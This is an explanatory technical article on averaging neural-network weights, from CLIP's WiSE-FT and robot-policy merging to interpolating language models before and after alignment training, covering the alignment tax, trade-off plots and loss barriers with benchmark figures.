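# Averaging model weights to recover capabilities after alignment training

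## What alignment training changes and what it means to average weights

Weight averaging, or weight interpolation, combines two neural networks into one by setting each weight (a number stored in the network) to a value between the corresponding weights in the originals. Researchers first used this form of averaging on image classifiers and later applied it to language models to undo some side effects of alignment training. Alignment training turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and declines harmful requests, but it can reduce the model's accuracy, the variety of its answers, or how well its confidence matches how often it is right. Averaging the weights from before and after alignment training can recover some of what was lost, without further training.

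### Weights and the stages of training

A language model is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations, and its weights are numbers used in those operations. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, defines weights as numerical parameters that help determine a model's output for a given input, and notes that the pretrained model, intermediate checkpoints and fine-tuned versions have different weights. All these versions use the same operations and the same number of weights (about three billion in a small model). Only the values differ, so each weight can be averaged with its counterpart in another version.

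Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over a huge body of text, mostly from the web. The resulting base model contains a lot of knowledge but makes a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how two models continue the same opening words about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush, then continues with senators, executive orders and facts about the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on Llama 3.1, answers in two sentences and stops.

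Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) closes most of that gap by continuing next-token training on example prompts paired with good responses. Preference training usually starts from the resulting SFT model and uses judgments about which responses are better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a separate reward model to predict those judgments, then adjusts the language model so that its responses earn higher rewards. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Rejection sampling generates several responses to each prompt, keeps the ones a reward model ranks highest, and fine-tunes the language model on those.

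Current recipes are longer than this. Lambert describes pipelines that add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and others that train about ten specialist models and then distill them into one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that capability gains increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training. So "before alignment" and "after alignment" can each refer to any of several models, and a claim about how much capability alignment removes is hard to interpret without knowing which two models are being compared.

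### The alignment tax as a measurement

The alignment tax is the loss of capability, calibration or diversity that alignment training causes, relative to the model it started from. It is measured by comparing the two models' scores on the same tests. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as the pretrained model's score on a suite of general tests minus the safety-aligned model's score. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces the pretrained model's score with that of the reference model used in preference training. A positive number means a loss under both definitions, but the two numbers can differ considerably for the same aligned model.

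The data behind InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, show how much. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, took GPT-3 as the base model, fine-tuned it on about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations, and then ran RLHF. They used the phrase "alignment tax" for the drops they saw on public benchmarks. One of these was DROP, a reading-comprehension test whose questions require counting or comparing figures in a passage. Its F1 score measures the overlap between the model's answer and the right one. These are the scores of the largest model, with 175 billion parameters:

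| Prompt | Base model | After SFT | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 27.53 | 15.79 | 13.08 |
| With worked examples | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 |

When the prompt contains only the question, the whole pipeline lowers the score by 14.45 points, and SFT accounts for 11.74 of them. When the prompt includes worked examples, SFT causes no loss and RLHF lowers the score by 8.07 points. The table therefore shows a larger loss from instruction tuning or from preference training, depending on the prompt. Part of the question-only loss may also come from format, since F1 penalises extra words and a model trained to write full replies will tend to add them.

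The same RLHF model improved on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where its score without examples in the prompt rose from 0.563 to 0.704. The alignment tax therefore varies by test, and an average over tests can hide a large loss in one of them. Ouyang and colleagues reduced the tax by mixing pretraining text back into the RLHF stage, which raised the DROP score with examples in the prompt to 33.34. This method requires the pretraining data and another training run, and weight averaging is appealing largely because it requires neither.

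Alignment training can also harm more than accuracy. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) collects earlier evidence that alignment worsens calibration, narrows the range of a model's outputs and lowers some reasoning scores. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) compared Google's Gemma-3-27B base model with its official instruction-tuned release on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 49.4% to 47.8%, but calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated confidence and the rate of correct answers, rose from 0.04 to 0.48.

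None of this makes an alignment tax inevitable. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), researchers replaced 5% of a reinforcement-learning data mix with alignment-focused data, and the resulting model matched or beat the baseline on every capability test. On the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, it scored 0.305 against the baseline's 0.234. However, the baseline was a second model trained with the same amount of compute, not the same model before training. The comparison therefore measures alignment data against other uses of that compute, not how much capability the model lost during training.

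### The interpolation formula

Write θ₀ for the full list of weights of the earlier model and θ₁ for the list of the later one. The averaged model has the weights

θ(α) = (1 − α)·θ₀ + α·θ₁

where α, the mixing ratio, is the share of the later model. At α = 0 the formula returns the earlier model, and at α = 1 the later one. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, used exactly this expression for image classifiers, and Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, carried it over to language models before and after RLHF.

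For example, suppose a network has only two weights, which are (1.0, 2.0) in the earlier model and (1.4, 1.0) in the later one. If α is 0.25, the first weight becomes 0.75 × 1.0 + 0.25 × 1.4 = 1.1, and the second becomes 0.75 × 2.0 + 0.25 × 1.0 = 1.75. A real merge repeats this calculation for each of a few billion weights, which doesn't require a GPU.

There is a second way to write this which turns out to be handy. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, define a task vector τ as the fine-tuned weights minus the weights the fine-tuning started from. In the example, τ = (0.4, −1.0). Rearranging the formula gives

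θ(α) = θ₀ + α·τ

so the averaged model is the starting point plus a fraction of the change that training made. A quarter of τ is (0.1, −0.25), and adding it to (1.0, 2.0) gives (1.1, 1.75) again. In this form, averaging amounts to scaling alignment training down after the fact.

Some studies replace the straight line with an arc. Spherical linear interpolation (SLERP) treats each list of weights as an arrow from the origin, takes the angle Ω between the two arrows, and sets

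θ(α) = [sin((1 − α)Ω)·θ₀ + sin(αΩ)·θ₁] / sin Ω

SLERP uses the extra trigonometry to avoid shrinking the weights. If two arrows are equally long but point in different directions, every point on the straight line between their tips is closer to the origin than the tips are, so plain averaging produces a shorter arrow. SLERP keeps the length constant in that case. In the two-weight example, the angle is about 28 degrees and SLERP gives roughly (1.13, 1.79), a slightly longer arrow than the (1.1, 1.75) from plain averaging.

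As the angle gets smaller, the two coefficients approach 1 − α and α, and SLERP becomes ordinary averaging. Fine-tuning often moves weights very little. *Altair-Nidhogg* (Khan, R and P, 2026) fine-tuned a small model that answers multiple-choice questions and found 16% of its weights bit-for-bit unchanged, because the updates were too small to survive rounding. Hu and colleagues used SLERP for their main results and ordinary averaging as a check. The two methods traced different paths but led to the same conclusion, so the choice between them probably matters less than the choice of α.

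### Averaging weights and averaging outputs

An older way to combine two models is to run both on the same input and average their outputs. This is easy to confuse with weight averaging, and Wortsman and colleagues show that the two methods give identical results if fine-tuning changes only a final linear layer.

Deeper networks multiply weights together, so averaging their weights is no longer equivalent to averaging their outputs. Suppose the two-weight network multiplies its input by the first weight and then by the second. For an input of 1, the earlier model outputs 1.0 × 2.0 = 2.0 and the later one outputs 1.4 × 1.0 = 1.4. Averaging those outputs at α = 0.25 gives 1.85, while averaging the weights gives a model that outputs 1.1 × 1.75 = 1.925. The gap is small here, but the algebra doesn't limit its size, and the line between two arbitrary networks can pass through useless models.

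In exchange for that risk, weight averaging saves compute and memory. It produces a single model of the usual size and speed, whereas output averaging runs every query through both models and keeps both in memory. The extra computation does not always improve results. When Khan and colleagues combined four specialist versions of their multiple-choice model, the weight average kept 52% of the specialists' gains in skill. Ensembles that combined predictions kept between 26% and 54%, depending on the method, and needed four or five passes per question. That is one small model with synthetic test data, so it would be rash to expect the same ranking elsewhere.

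### Reading a trade-off plot

Most results in this field are plots of something alignment training improves, such as reward or instruction following, against something it may damage, such as accuracy on a knowledge test. The earlier and later models are two points on the plot. Evaluating averaged models at α = 0.1, 0.2 and so on adds points between them, which together trace a curve.

Suppose the base model scores 20 on instruction following and 50 on knowledge, while the aligned model scores 80 and 44. An average at α = 0.5 scores 65 and 49, and one at α = 0.25 scores 35 and 48. There is no reason to choose the α = 0.25 model, because the α = 0.5 model scores higher on both measures. Any of the other three could be the best choice, depending on how much someone values each skill. These three form the Pareto front, the set of models for which no other available model is at least as good on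 every measure and better on at least one.

However, a model can be on the front and still do worse than the two original models used without merging. If only the originals were available for comparison, a model scoring 50 on instruction following and 45 on knowledge would be on the front, since neither original beats it on both axes. But sending each query to one of the originals at random, with equal odds, gives expected scores of 50 and 47. Varying the odds traces the straight line between the endpoints, called the chord baseline, and a useful curve has to rise above it. The α = 0.5 model is above this line, since it scores 65 on instruction following and 49 on knowledge, while the chord at 65 gives only 45.5 on knowledge.

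Averaging weights can work better or worse than choosing between the two models by coin flip. Khan and colleagues also averaged their plain fine-tuned model half and half with each of four specialists and measured how much of the specialist's advantage survived. A fair coin flip would keep 50%. Three of the averages kept 75%, 77% and 83%. The fourth, with a specialist trained to resist misleading instructions planted in the text, kept 33%, less than the coin flip would, but the test had just 106 items, so the exact figure is unreliable.

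The straight line between two models' scores gives the exact accuracy of a random mix of the two, because accuracy is an average over questions. The mix's calibration error may be lower than the line suggests, but not higher, because the models' errors can partly cancel when one is underconfident and the other overconfident. Hu and colleagues draw such a line on their plots of accuracy against calibration error, and their averaged models beat it. On calibration, beating the line can be slightly easier than beating an actual random mix.

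### Ratios from different starting points

The meaning of a ratio of 0.5 depends on which two models a study averages. Hu and colleagues interpolate from the base model to the released instruction-tuned model, so their range covers everything the developer did after pretraining. Lin and colleagues first ran SFT on their base model, then interpolated from that SFT model to the RLHF model. Researchers do not always make this distinction. Hu and colleagues, for example, describe the earlier work as interpolating between pretrained and RLHF-tuned models, although it starts from the SFT model.

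Task vectors make the difference plain. Let τ_SFT be the change that SFT made and τ_pref the change that preference training made afterwards. Then the two kinds of average are

from the base model: θ_base + α·(τ_SFT + τ_pref)

from the SFT model: θ_base + τ_SFT + α·τ_pref

At α = 0.5, the first formula halves the weight changes from both instruction tuning and preference training, while the second halves only those from preference training. The two formulas give the same model only at α = 1. At α = 0, the first gives a model that only continues text, and the second gives one that already answers questions. A good ratio from one kind of study therefore can't be used to predict a good ratio in the other.

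## Interpolating zero-shot and fine-tuned image models

The first strong evidence that averaging weights can restore capabilities lost in fine-tuning came from image classification. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images to text, on a standard collection of photographs. The model got better at classifying those photographs but worse at classifying sketches, paintings and unusual pictures of the same objects. Averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning restored the lost accuracy and kept the improvement on the photographs.

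### Zero-shot classification with CLIP

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. OpenAI trained the two together on images and captions from the web, so that an image's embedding is closer to its own caption's embedding than to those of other captions. To classify a picture, a user writes one caption per class, such as "a photo of a lemon", and embeds them all. CLIP predicts the class whose caption embedding has the largest inner product with the image embedding. This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP has not been trained on labelled examples for the task.

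If g(x) is the embedding of image x and W is a matrix with one caption embedding per column, the class scores are g(x)ᵀW. This has the same form as a classifier with a linear final layer, so CLIP works as a classifier before any fine-tuning, and fine-tuning can start that layer from W instead of from random numbers.

### Distribution shift and effective robustness

The photographs came from ImageNet, which sorts its images into 1,000 classes. A distribution shift is a difference between the images a model trains on and the images it later processes. Wortsman and colleagues focus on natural shifts, which come from how people made or gathered the images rather than from later alterations, and use five test sets. ImageNet-V2 is a new attempt to reproduce the original test set, ImageNet-R contains renditions such as paintings and sculptures, and ImageNet Sketch contains drawings. ObjectNet shows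 objects in varied scenes, and ImageNet-A consists of natural images that an older network misclassified.

Accuracy on these sets is hard to interpret on its own, because a better classifier tends to do better on everything. Among models trained only on ImageNet, accuracy there predicts accuracy on a shifted set quite well. Write β for the function that makes this prediction. The effective robustness of a model f is its accuracy beyond the prediction:

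ρ(f) = Acc_shift(f) − β(Acc_ImageNet(f))

If ordinary models that score 80% on ImageNet score about 60% on sketches, a model that scores 80% on ImageNet and 70% on sketches has an effective robustness of 10 points. Zero-shot CLIP was the first model to do consistently well on this measure across the five shifts. Fine-tuning lowers CLIP's effective robustness because it raises ImageNet accuracy, and therefore the accuracy expected on the shifted images, while reducing the actual accuracy on those images.

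### WiSE-FT

The method of Wortsman and colleagues, WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning), has two steps. The first is ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet, with W as the starting value of the final layer. The second is the interpolation formula, with the zero-shot model as θ₀ and the fine-tuned model as θ₁. These are the accuracies, in percent, for CLIP ViT-L/14@336px, a large version that reads images 336 pixels across:

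| Test set | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 86.2 | 86.8 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.5 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 79.8 | 89.4 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 60.9 | 57.9 | 64.7 |
| ObjectNet | 69.1 | 63.3 | 71.1 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7 | 65.4 | 79.9 |
| Average of the five shifts | 73.4 | 68.6 | 76.9 |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 9.6 points on ImageNet but lowered average accuracy on the distribution shifts by 4.8 points, with the largest drop on ImageNet-A. The equally weighted average of the two models is more accurate than either the zero-shot or the fine-tuned model on all six test sets. The chord baseline at α = 0.5 is 81.4 on ImageNet and 71.0 on the shifts, and the averaged model exceeds each by more than five points.

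Moving a tenth of the way back toward the zero-shot model, to α = 0.9, recovers 2.6 points on the distribution shifts and raises ImageNet accuracy to 86.7%. Accuracy on the shifts peaks at 77.4% with α = 0.35, and ImageNet accuracy peaks at 87.1% with α between 0.6 and 0.7. Because accuracy changes little across the middle of the range, Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when there is no other basis for choosing a value.

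That default isn't free for every model. They also tried ALIGN, which resembles CLIP but learned from a different dataset, BASIC-L, another image-text model, and ViT-H/14, a plain image classifier. ViT-H/14 has no text encoder, so they built its zero-shot version by matching 973 ImageNet classes by hand to classes it already knew. Each cell gives ImageNet accuracy, then the average over the shifts:

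| Model | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALIGN | 76.4 / 74.6 | 88.2 / 75.0 | 86.3 / 78.4 |
| ViT-H/14 | 72.9 / 65.3 | 85.4 / 69.8 | 82.9 / 72.1 |
| BASIC-L | 85.6 / 84.1 | 87.5 / 76.3 | 87.9 / 83.4 |

For ALIGN and ViT-H/14, α = 0.5 lowers ImageNet accuracy by about two points. At α = 0.8, ViT-H/14 recovers nearly all of that loss (85.2) and still averages 72.0 on the shifts. BASIC-L does better with a smaller α. Its zero-shot model was so robust that averaging at α = 0.5 slightly lowers accuracy on the shifts, while α = 0.2 gives 87.5 on ImageNet and 85.0 on the shifts.

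### Gentler fine-tuning as an alternative

In tests on a smaller model, CLIP ViT-B/16, Wortsman and colleagues could not match the interpolation curve by fine-tuning more gently. They varied the learning rate, the length of training and the stopping point, and they tried a penalty on distance from the starting weights. Raising the learning rate from 10⁻⁷ to 3·10⁻⁵, for example, raised accuracy on ImageNet by 5 points but lowered it under distribution shift by 8.

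The damage is also hard to detect from ImageNet accuracy alone. Two ten-epoch runs, with learning rates of 3·10⁻⁵ and 3·10⁻⁶, differed by only 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 under distribution shift. With interpolation, a developer can fine-tune once and then try any number of mixing ratios, but they still need some shifted data to compare them.

One alternative did reach the curve, and it is itself a form of weight averaging. An exponential moving average (EMA) keeps a running average μ of the weights during training. If w_t is the list of weights after step t and d is a decay rate just below 1, the update is

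μ_t = d·μ_{t−1} + (1 − d)·w_t

If μ starts at the zero-shot weights θ₀, then after T steps it works out to

μ_T = d^T·θ₀ + (1 − d^T)·w̄

where w̄ is a weighted average of the weights visited along the way. This is the interpolation formula again, with α = 1 − d^T and w̄ in place of the final fine-tuned weights. An EMA that starts from the zero-shot model is therefore WiSE-FT with a smoothed endpoint, so it's no surprise that it traces the same curve.

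### Why the average can beat both models

If fine-tuning changes only the final layer, averaging weights is the same as averaging the two models' class scores. Wortsman and colleagues give two reasons why averaging scores helps. First, the models make different mistakes, so on many images exactly one of them is right. Second, each model is more confident where it is more accurate, which is on ImageNet for the fine-tuned model and under distribution shift for the zero-shot model. Confidence here means the margin, the gap between the highest and second-highest class scores.

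Suppose the zero-shot model gives a sketched lemon a score of 9 for "lemon" and 4 for "tennis ball", while the fine-tuned model gives 5 and 6. The averages are 7 and 5, so the combined prediction is correct, because the zero-shot model had the larger margin. On an ordinary photograph, the same arithmetic tends to favour the fine-tuned model. Consistent with this, when the two models disagree, the average matches the zero-shot model more often than not on every shift except ImageNet-V2, whose images are the most like ImageNet's.

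The argument doesn't require the models to share any weights. Wortsman and colleagues combined the outputs of zero-shot CLIP with those of EfficientNet-B6, which other researchers had trained separately. Compared with EfficientNet alone, weighting the two outputs equally raised average accuracy on the distribution shifts from 62.3% to 75.9% and lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 86.5% to 86.2%.

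However, the best results come from fine-tuning the whole network, where the explanation is no longer exact. With only the last layer fine-tuned, the α = 0.5 model scores 83.7 on ImageNet, 1.5 points below the fine-tuned classifier, but it scores 0.6 points above when the whole network is fine-tuned. Averaging weights would still be equivalent to averaging outputs if the network's output changed linearly with its weights between the two models. Fine-tuning may come close to that, but Wortsman and colleagues observe a difference between the two kinds of averaging in practice.

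Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence that averaging weights and averaging outputs differ in their effects inside the network. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, they compared internal representations using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. The fine-tuned model scored 0.40 against the zero-shot model. Averaging the two models' representations raised this to 0.67, while averaging their weights raised it to 0.83, so weight averaging brings the internal geometry closer to the original than output averaging would. The restoration is still partial. By their count, 19% of the original model's features survive fine-tuning and 43% survive in the averaged model. Complementary outputs also don't explain why accuracy stays high along the line between the two sets of weights, a separate property called linear mode connectivity.

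### Adding a task without losing the old ones

WiSE-FT improves a model on a task it already does fairly well. In *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) applied the same formula to tasks that CLIP does badly, such as reading house numbers or recognising traffic signs, aiming to add the new skill while preserving accuracy on other tasks. Their method, PAINT, keeps the final layer frozen at the caption embeddings during fine-tuning, so the patched model can still classify images into any list of classes someone writes down. They chose α to maximise average accuracy on held-out images from both the new task and an old one.

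On nine such tasks, patched one at a time, CLIP ViT-L/14 gained 15 to 60 points of accuracy and lost less than one point on ImageNet. After patching on half the classes in a satellite-image dataset, the model was also 7.3 points more accurate on the other half, which it had never trained on.

Interpolation matters more when the tasks arrive one after another, because each round of fine-tuning can worsen performance on earlier tasks. A smaller model fine-tuned on the nine tasks in sequence scored 4.6 points below the original CLIP on the average of old and new tasks. With interpolation after each round, it scored 11 points above the original. Fine-tuning on all nine tasks at once worked better still, when the data for all of them was available.

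Larger models were easier to patch. Ilharco and colleagues found the best old-task accuracy and the best new-task accuracy anywhere on the interpolation line, then measured how far a single model on the line fell short of both. The shortfall shrank with model size. Larger models' weights also changed less during fine-tuning, which is a plausible explanation. In these experiments, interpolation matched the trade-offs from early stopping and penalties on weight movement but did not clearly beat them. Its main advantage for patching may therefore be that it avoids retraining the model for each point on the trade-off curve.

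### Comparison with newer methods

Later methods build the restraint into fine-tuning. FLYP fine-tunes CLIP with its original image-caption matching objective. SAE-FT, from Morelli and colleagues, penalises the use of features that were inactive in the original model. In their comparison on ViT-B/16, SAE-FT scores 82.9 on ImageNet and averages 64.6 on four distribution shifts, compared with 82.6 and 60.6 for FLYP and 81.7 and 64.4 for WiSE-FT.

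WiSE-FT's entry is the published result at α = 0.5, but the original sweep includes other values of α. At α = 0.4, the average on the same four shifts is 64.9, slightly above SAE-FT, but ImageNet accuracy drops to 80.5. The highest ImageNet accuracy on the line is 82.6, where the shifts average at most 62.8. SAE-FT is therefore better than any point on this line if both measures count, but the improvement is small after five years of work.

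*The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) compares WiSE-FT with similar methods, including FLYP. The two score nearly the same on ImageNet (82.5 for WiSE-FT and 82.6 for FLYP), but WiSE-FT averages 66.6 on three distribution shifts, compared with 64.7 for FLYP. On images altered by an adversary to fool the classifier, zero-shot CLIP and the fine-tuned model both score essentially zero. Averaging their weights therefore has no robustness to recover, and the averaged model also scores essentially zero.

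Results are less settled where the zero-shot model is weak. iWildCam tests how well a model identifies animals in images from automatic cameras in new locations, scored by F1. Wortsman and colleagues report 15.5 for their large zero-shot model, 39.9 after fine-tuning and 46.1 at α = 0.5. Morelli and colleagues, using the smaller ViT-B/16, report 35.6 for plain fine-tuning, but 30.8 for WiSE-FT at α = 0.5 and 33.1 at the best α. The 33.1 is odd because α = 1 is plain fine-tuning, so the best α should score at least 35.6. Morelli and colleagues took the plain fine-tuning score from another paper, so the two numbers probably come from different training runs.

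Work on Mixout, a related method, gives a plausible reason to expect WiSE-FT to struggle on iWildCam. Mixout randomly swaps fine-tuned weights for the original ones during training, so it also pulls a model back towards its starting point. Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling*, argue that this pull helps when the original model already suits the task, but can hold the model back when the task requires a lot of adaptation, as iWildCam does. By the same reasoning, a weak starting model would be a warning sign for WiSE-FT, though the gain that Wortsman and colleagues report shows that the method can still work.

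Researchers also use interpolation to study how reversible fine-tuning is. In *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026), a model fine-tuned to tell bird species apart scored 71.6 on one measure of performance on a held-out set of birds. Averaging its weights equally with the original model's (α = 0.5) raised that score to 82.3, while the corresponding score on the target birds stayed at about 91. This shows that one set of weights can support both skills, but not that the fine-tuned model had kept the older skill, since the average also includes the original weights.

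Applied work often chooses the ratio less carefully. *ZooClaw-FashionSigLIP2* (2026), a system for finding clothes by image, uses WiSE-FT and picks the best of ten ratios by their scores on the evaluation benchmarks. The paper justifies this by arguing that tuning a single number leaves little room for overfitting. That is reasonable to a point, but the reported score is still the best of ten tries.

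### Robot policies

Robotics has a similar problem with much less data. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Developers pretrain it on many tasks and then fine-tune it on perhaps a hundred demonstrations of a new one, and it often overfits to those demonstrations. In *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025) averaged the model's weights from before and after fine-tuning, a method they call RETAIN.

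In the RETAIN experiments, researchers taught a real robot arm to wipe a whiteboard and to put plates in a drying rack, then changed the objects, backgrounds and camera views. Other fine-tuning methods then succeeded in about 30–50% of trials. RETAIN succeeded in more than 60% with the plates and close to 80% with the whiteboard, and it matched the original policy on 44 older tasks. The researchers chose α from three values on one altered scene and tested on two others, which kept the choice fairly independent of the test results.

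The benefit of averaging depends on the original policy's capabilities. Yadav and colleagues repeated the plates experiment with policies pretrained on about 20,000 episodes, on about 75,000, and on those 75,000 plus a large private collection. The advantage of averaging under changed conditions grew with each larger dataset. In simulation, success fell to nearly zero when α was too low, because the averaged policy was too close to the original to perform the new task.

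*RAFT* (Grover, Kolobov and Shah, 2026) later reported less favourable results for RETAIN. In simulated pick-and-place, RETAIN and plain fine-tuning performed essentially the same, with 79% and 80% success. On a two-armed robot that had to open a box and put a toy inside, RETAIN succeeded in 29% of trials and plain fine-tuning in 35%. Grover and colleagues' own method, which first trains a small add-on to describe the relevant objects and movements, then freezes the add-on while the policy learns to act, reached 83% in simulation and 70% on the robot. These results don't contradict those of Yadav and colleagues, because the base policies and robots differ, but they show that averaging is not a dependable fix for a policy that has learned too narrowly.

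Good ratios don't transfer reliably between settings. Yadav and colleagues got their best result in one simulated task by keeping the fine-tuned vision and action weights unchanged and setting α = 0.8 for the language weights. *Domain Arithmetic* (2026), which adapts a policy from a single demonstration, found that the best RETAIN ratios were 0.6 for vision, 0.4 for language and 0.2 for action.

### When the two models do different tasks

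In all of these successes, the two endpoints do the same task. CLIP names the object in a picture both before and after fine-tuning, and RETAIN's two policies both output robot movements. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues, 2026) tried a pair that do different tasks. One endpoint was PaliGemma, which answers questions about images in words. The other was an existing robot policy trained from PaliGemma, which had lost most of its ability to answer such questions.

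The policy succeeded in 70–88% of trials on three groups of simulated tasks. The averaged model succeeded in none with α at 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and in only 5–17% at 0.9. On a test of questions about images, PaliGemma scored 53.8 and the policy 9.9. Choosing between them by coin flip would give about 32, but the average at α = 0.5 scored 21.7. Averaging was therefore worse than the chord baseline on both skills, the reverse of the CLIP result. Aissi and colleagues did recover much of both skills by learning many separate ratios within each layer, so a usable blend existed, but not at any of the single ratios they tried. The change of task may not be the only cause of the failure, since training a robot policy probably also moves the weights much further than a hundred demonstrations would.

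Language models before and after alignment fall somewhere between these cases. An SFT model and the RLHF model trained from it both answer the user, so they are more like the two versions of CLIP. A base model and an assistant both predict tokens, but the base model may reasonably follow a question with more questions. The explanation based on margins also applies poorly to written replies. An ImageNet picture has one correct label, which the more confident model can supply. A reply can begin in many acceptable ways, and each word changes what should come next, so two models can predict different words without either being wrong.

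## Why the line between two models can stay good

Averaging the weights of two neural networks usually produces a useless one. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, averaged two large image classifiers that had been trained separately. The originals classified 85.8% and 83.0% of ImageNet test images correctly. The model halfway between them got 0.10%, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes. Averaging the models from before and after alignment training avoids this because the second starts from the first's weights, but researchers still disagree about why that helps and how reliably.

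### Measuring a loss barrier

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, measure the damage with a quantity now usually called the loss barrier. If E(θ) is the error of a network with weights θ, the barrier between θ₀ and θ₁ is

B = max over α of E(θ(α)) − ½·[E(θ₀) + E(θ₁)]

The error barrier between two networks is the highest error anywhere on the straight line between their weights, minus the average error of the two ends. If both networks are wrong 8% of the time and the worst model between them is wrong 90% of the time, the barrier is 82 points. Two networks have linear mode connectivity when the barrier is about zero. Frankle and colleagues count any barrier under 2 points, to allow for noise.

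Averaging two models' weights gives a point on the straight line between them, so error has to stay low along that line for averaging to be useful. Earlier researchers had found curved paths of nearly constant error between networks trained from different starting weights, but averaging doesn't produce the models along those curves.

The formula works well for two networks of equal quality, and *Model Merging* (2026) notes that a barrier of zero means the loss never rises above the average of the two ends. When the ends differ, though, the formula can give a barrier where there isn't one. Suppose the errors are 10% and 30%, and error rises steadily from one to the other. The maximum is 30 and the average is 20, so B is 10 points. Models before and after alignment often differ this much on a test, so it makes more sense to measure from the chord baseline:

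B_chord = max over α of { E(θ(α)) − [(1 − α)·E(θ₀) + α·E(θ₁)] }

This is zero in the example. When it is zero, no weighted average of the two models does worse than picking one of them at random, with each model's probability equal to its weight in the average.

### How much shared training is enough

To find out when barriers disappear, Frankle and colleagues trained an image classifier for k steps, made two copies, and finished training each with a different random order of images and different random alterations to them. Then they measured error along the line between the finished copies.

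With k = 0, the copies shared only their random initial weights, and error on the line rose to the level of random guessing for every network except the smallest, a digit classifier. This rise disappeared once the copies had also shared a small part of their training, which was 3% for ResNet-20 and 1.5% for VGG-16 on small images, and 20% for ResNet-50 and 16% for Inception-v3 on ImageNet.

Copies that split later also have less time to drift apart, which could have explained the result. Frankle and colleagues checked this on ResNet-20 and VGG-16 by training the copies for a full-length run after the split, and the barriers were indistinguishable from before. Something about the network's state early in training determines which region it ends up in. The result is a little weaker on the training images than on the test images, since Inception-v3 never lost its barrier on the training images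 in the range they tried.

Alignment training starts long after the first 20% of pretraining, which is encouraging. But these copies trained on the same images for the same task, and alignment training changes both the data and the goal.

In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained network on other kinds of images, including clip art, quick sketches and chest X-rays. They generally found no barrier on the line between two runs fine-tuned on the same new task, and some models on that line did slightly better than either end. They found clear barriers between two runs that started from random weights, even when both runs started from the same random weights.

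Fine-tuned runs also stay closer together. On DomainNet photographs, the distance between the weights of two fine-tuned models was 193, compared with 815 for two models trained from random weights. But distance alone can't explain the barrier. On the X-rays, the corresponding distances were similar, at 200 and 255, yet only the models trained from random weights had a barrier between them.

Neyshabur and colleagues say the fine-tuned models share a basin, a term they define more strictly than most. Their basin is a convex set of weights, so it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Error must be nearly constant inside the set and higher just outside it. For the photographs, they found such a set around a pair of fine-tuned models, with an average error of 21.1% and a typical deviation of at most 0.4 points. They required convexity because curved low-error paths seem to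 join almost any two solutions, so without it almost all solutions would count as being in one basin.

### Reordered hidden units

Separately trained networks average badly partly because many sets of weights can compute the same function. For example, a network might have one input x and two hidden units. Each unit multiplies x by an incoming weight and replaces negative results with zero, and the network adds the two results. If the incoming weights are 1 and −1, the output is |x|, because one unit handles positive inputs and the other handles negative ones. A second network with incoming weights −1 and 1 also computes |x|. Averaging the two networks makes both incoming weights 0, so the output is zero for every input.

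The networks differ only in the order of their hidden units. A layer with n units has n! orderings that compute the same function, as long as each unit's incoming and outgoing weights move with it. Nothing makes two training runs from different random weights settle on the same ordering.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have further symmetries of this kind. Their attention heads, which move information between tokens, can swap places. Within a head, the network multiplies a query matrix by a key matrix, so a compensating change to one can cancel any invertible change to the other. With some rearrangement of the normalisation steps, one rotation can also be applied throughout the network without changing its output.

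Li and Shen try to align two models without changing how either behaves. They first match hidden units and heads by the similarity of their weights. Then they sample random points on the line between the models and use gradient descent to adjust rotations and other continuous transformations of both models to lower the loss at those points.

They tested pairs of language models trained separately on similar data. These are the barriers in loss on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles:

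| Model pair | Plain averaging | After learned alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 6.28 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 0.23 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3.74 | 0.18 |
| OLMo-7B | 8.10 | 1.53 |

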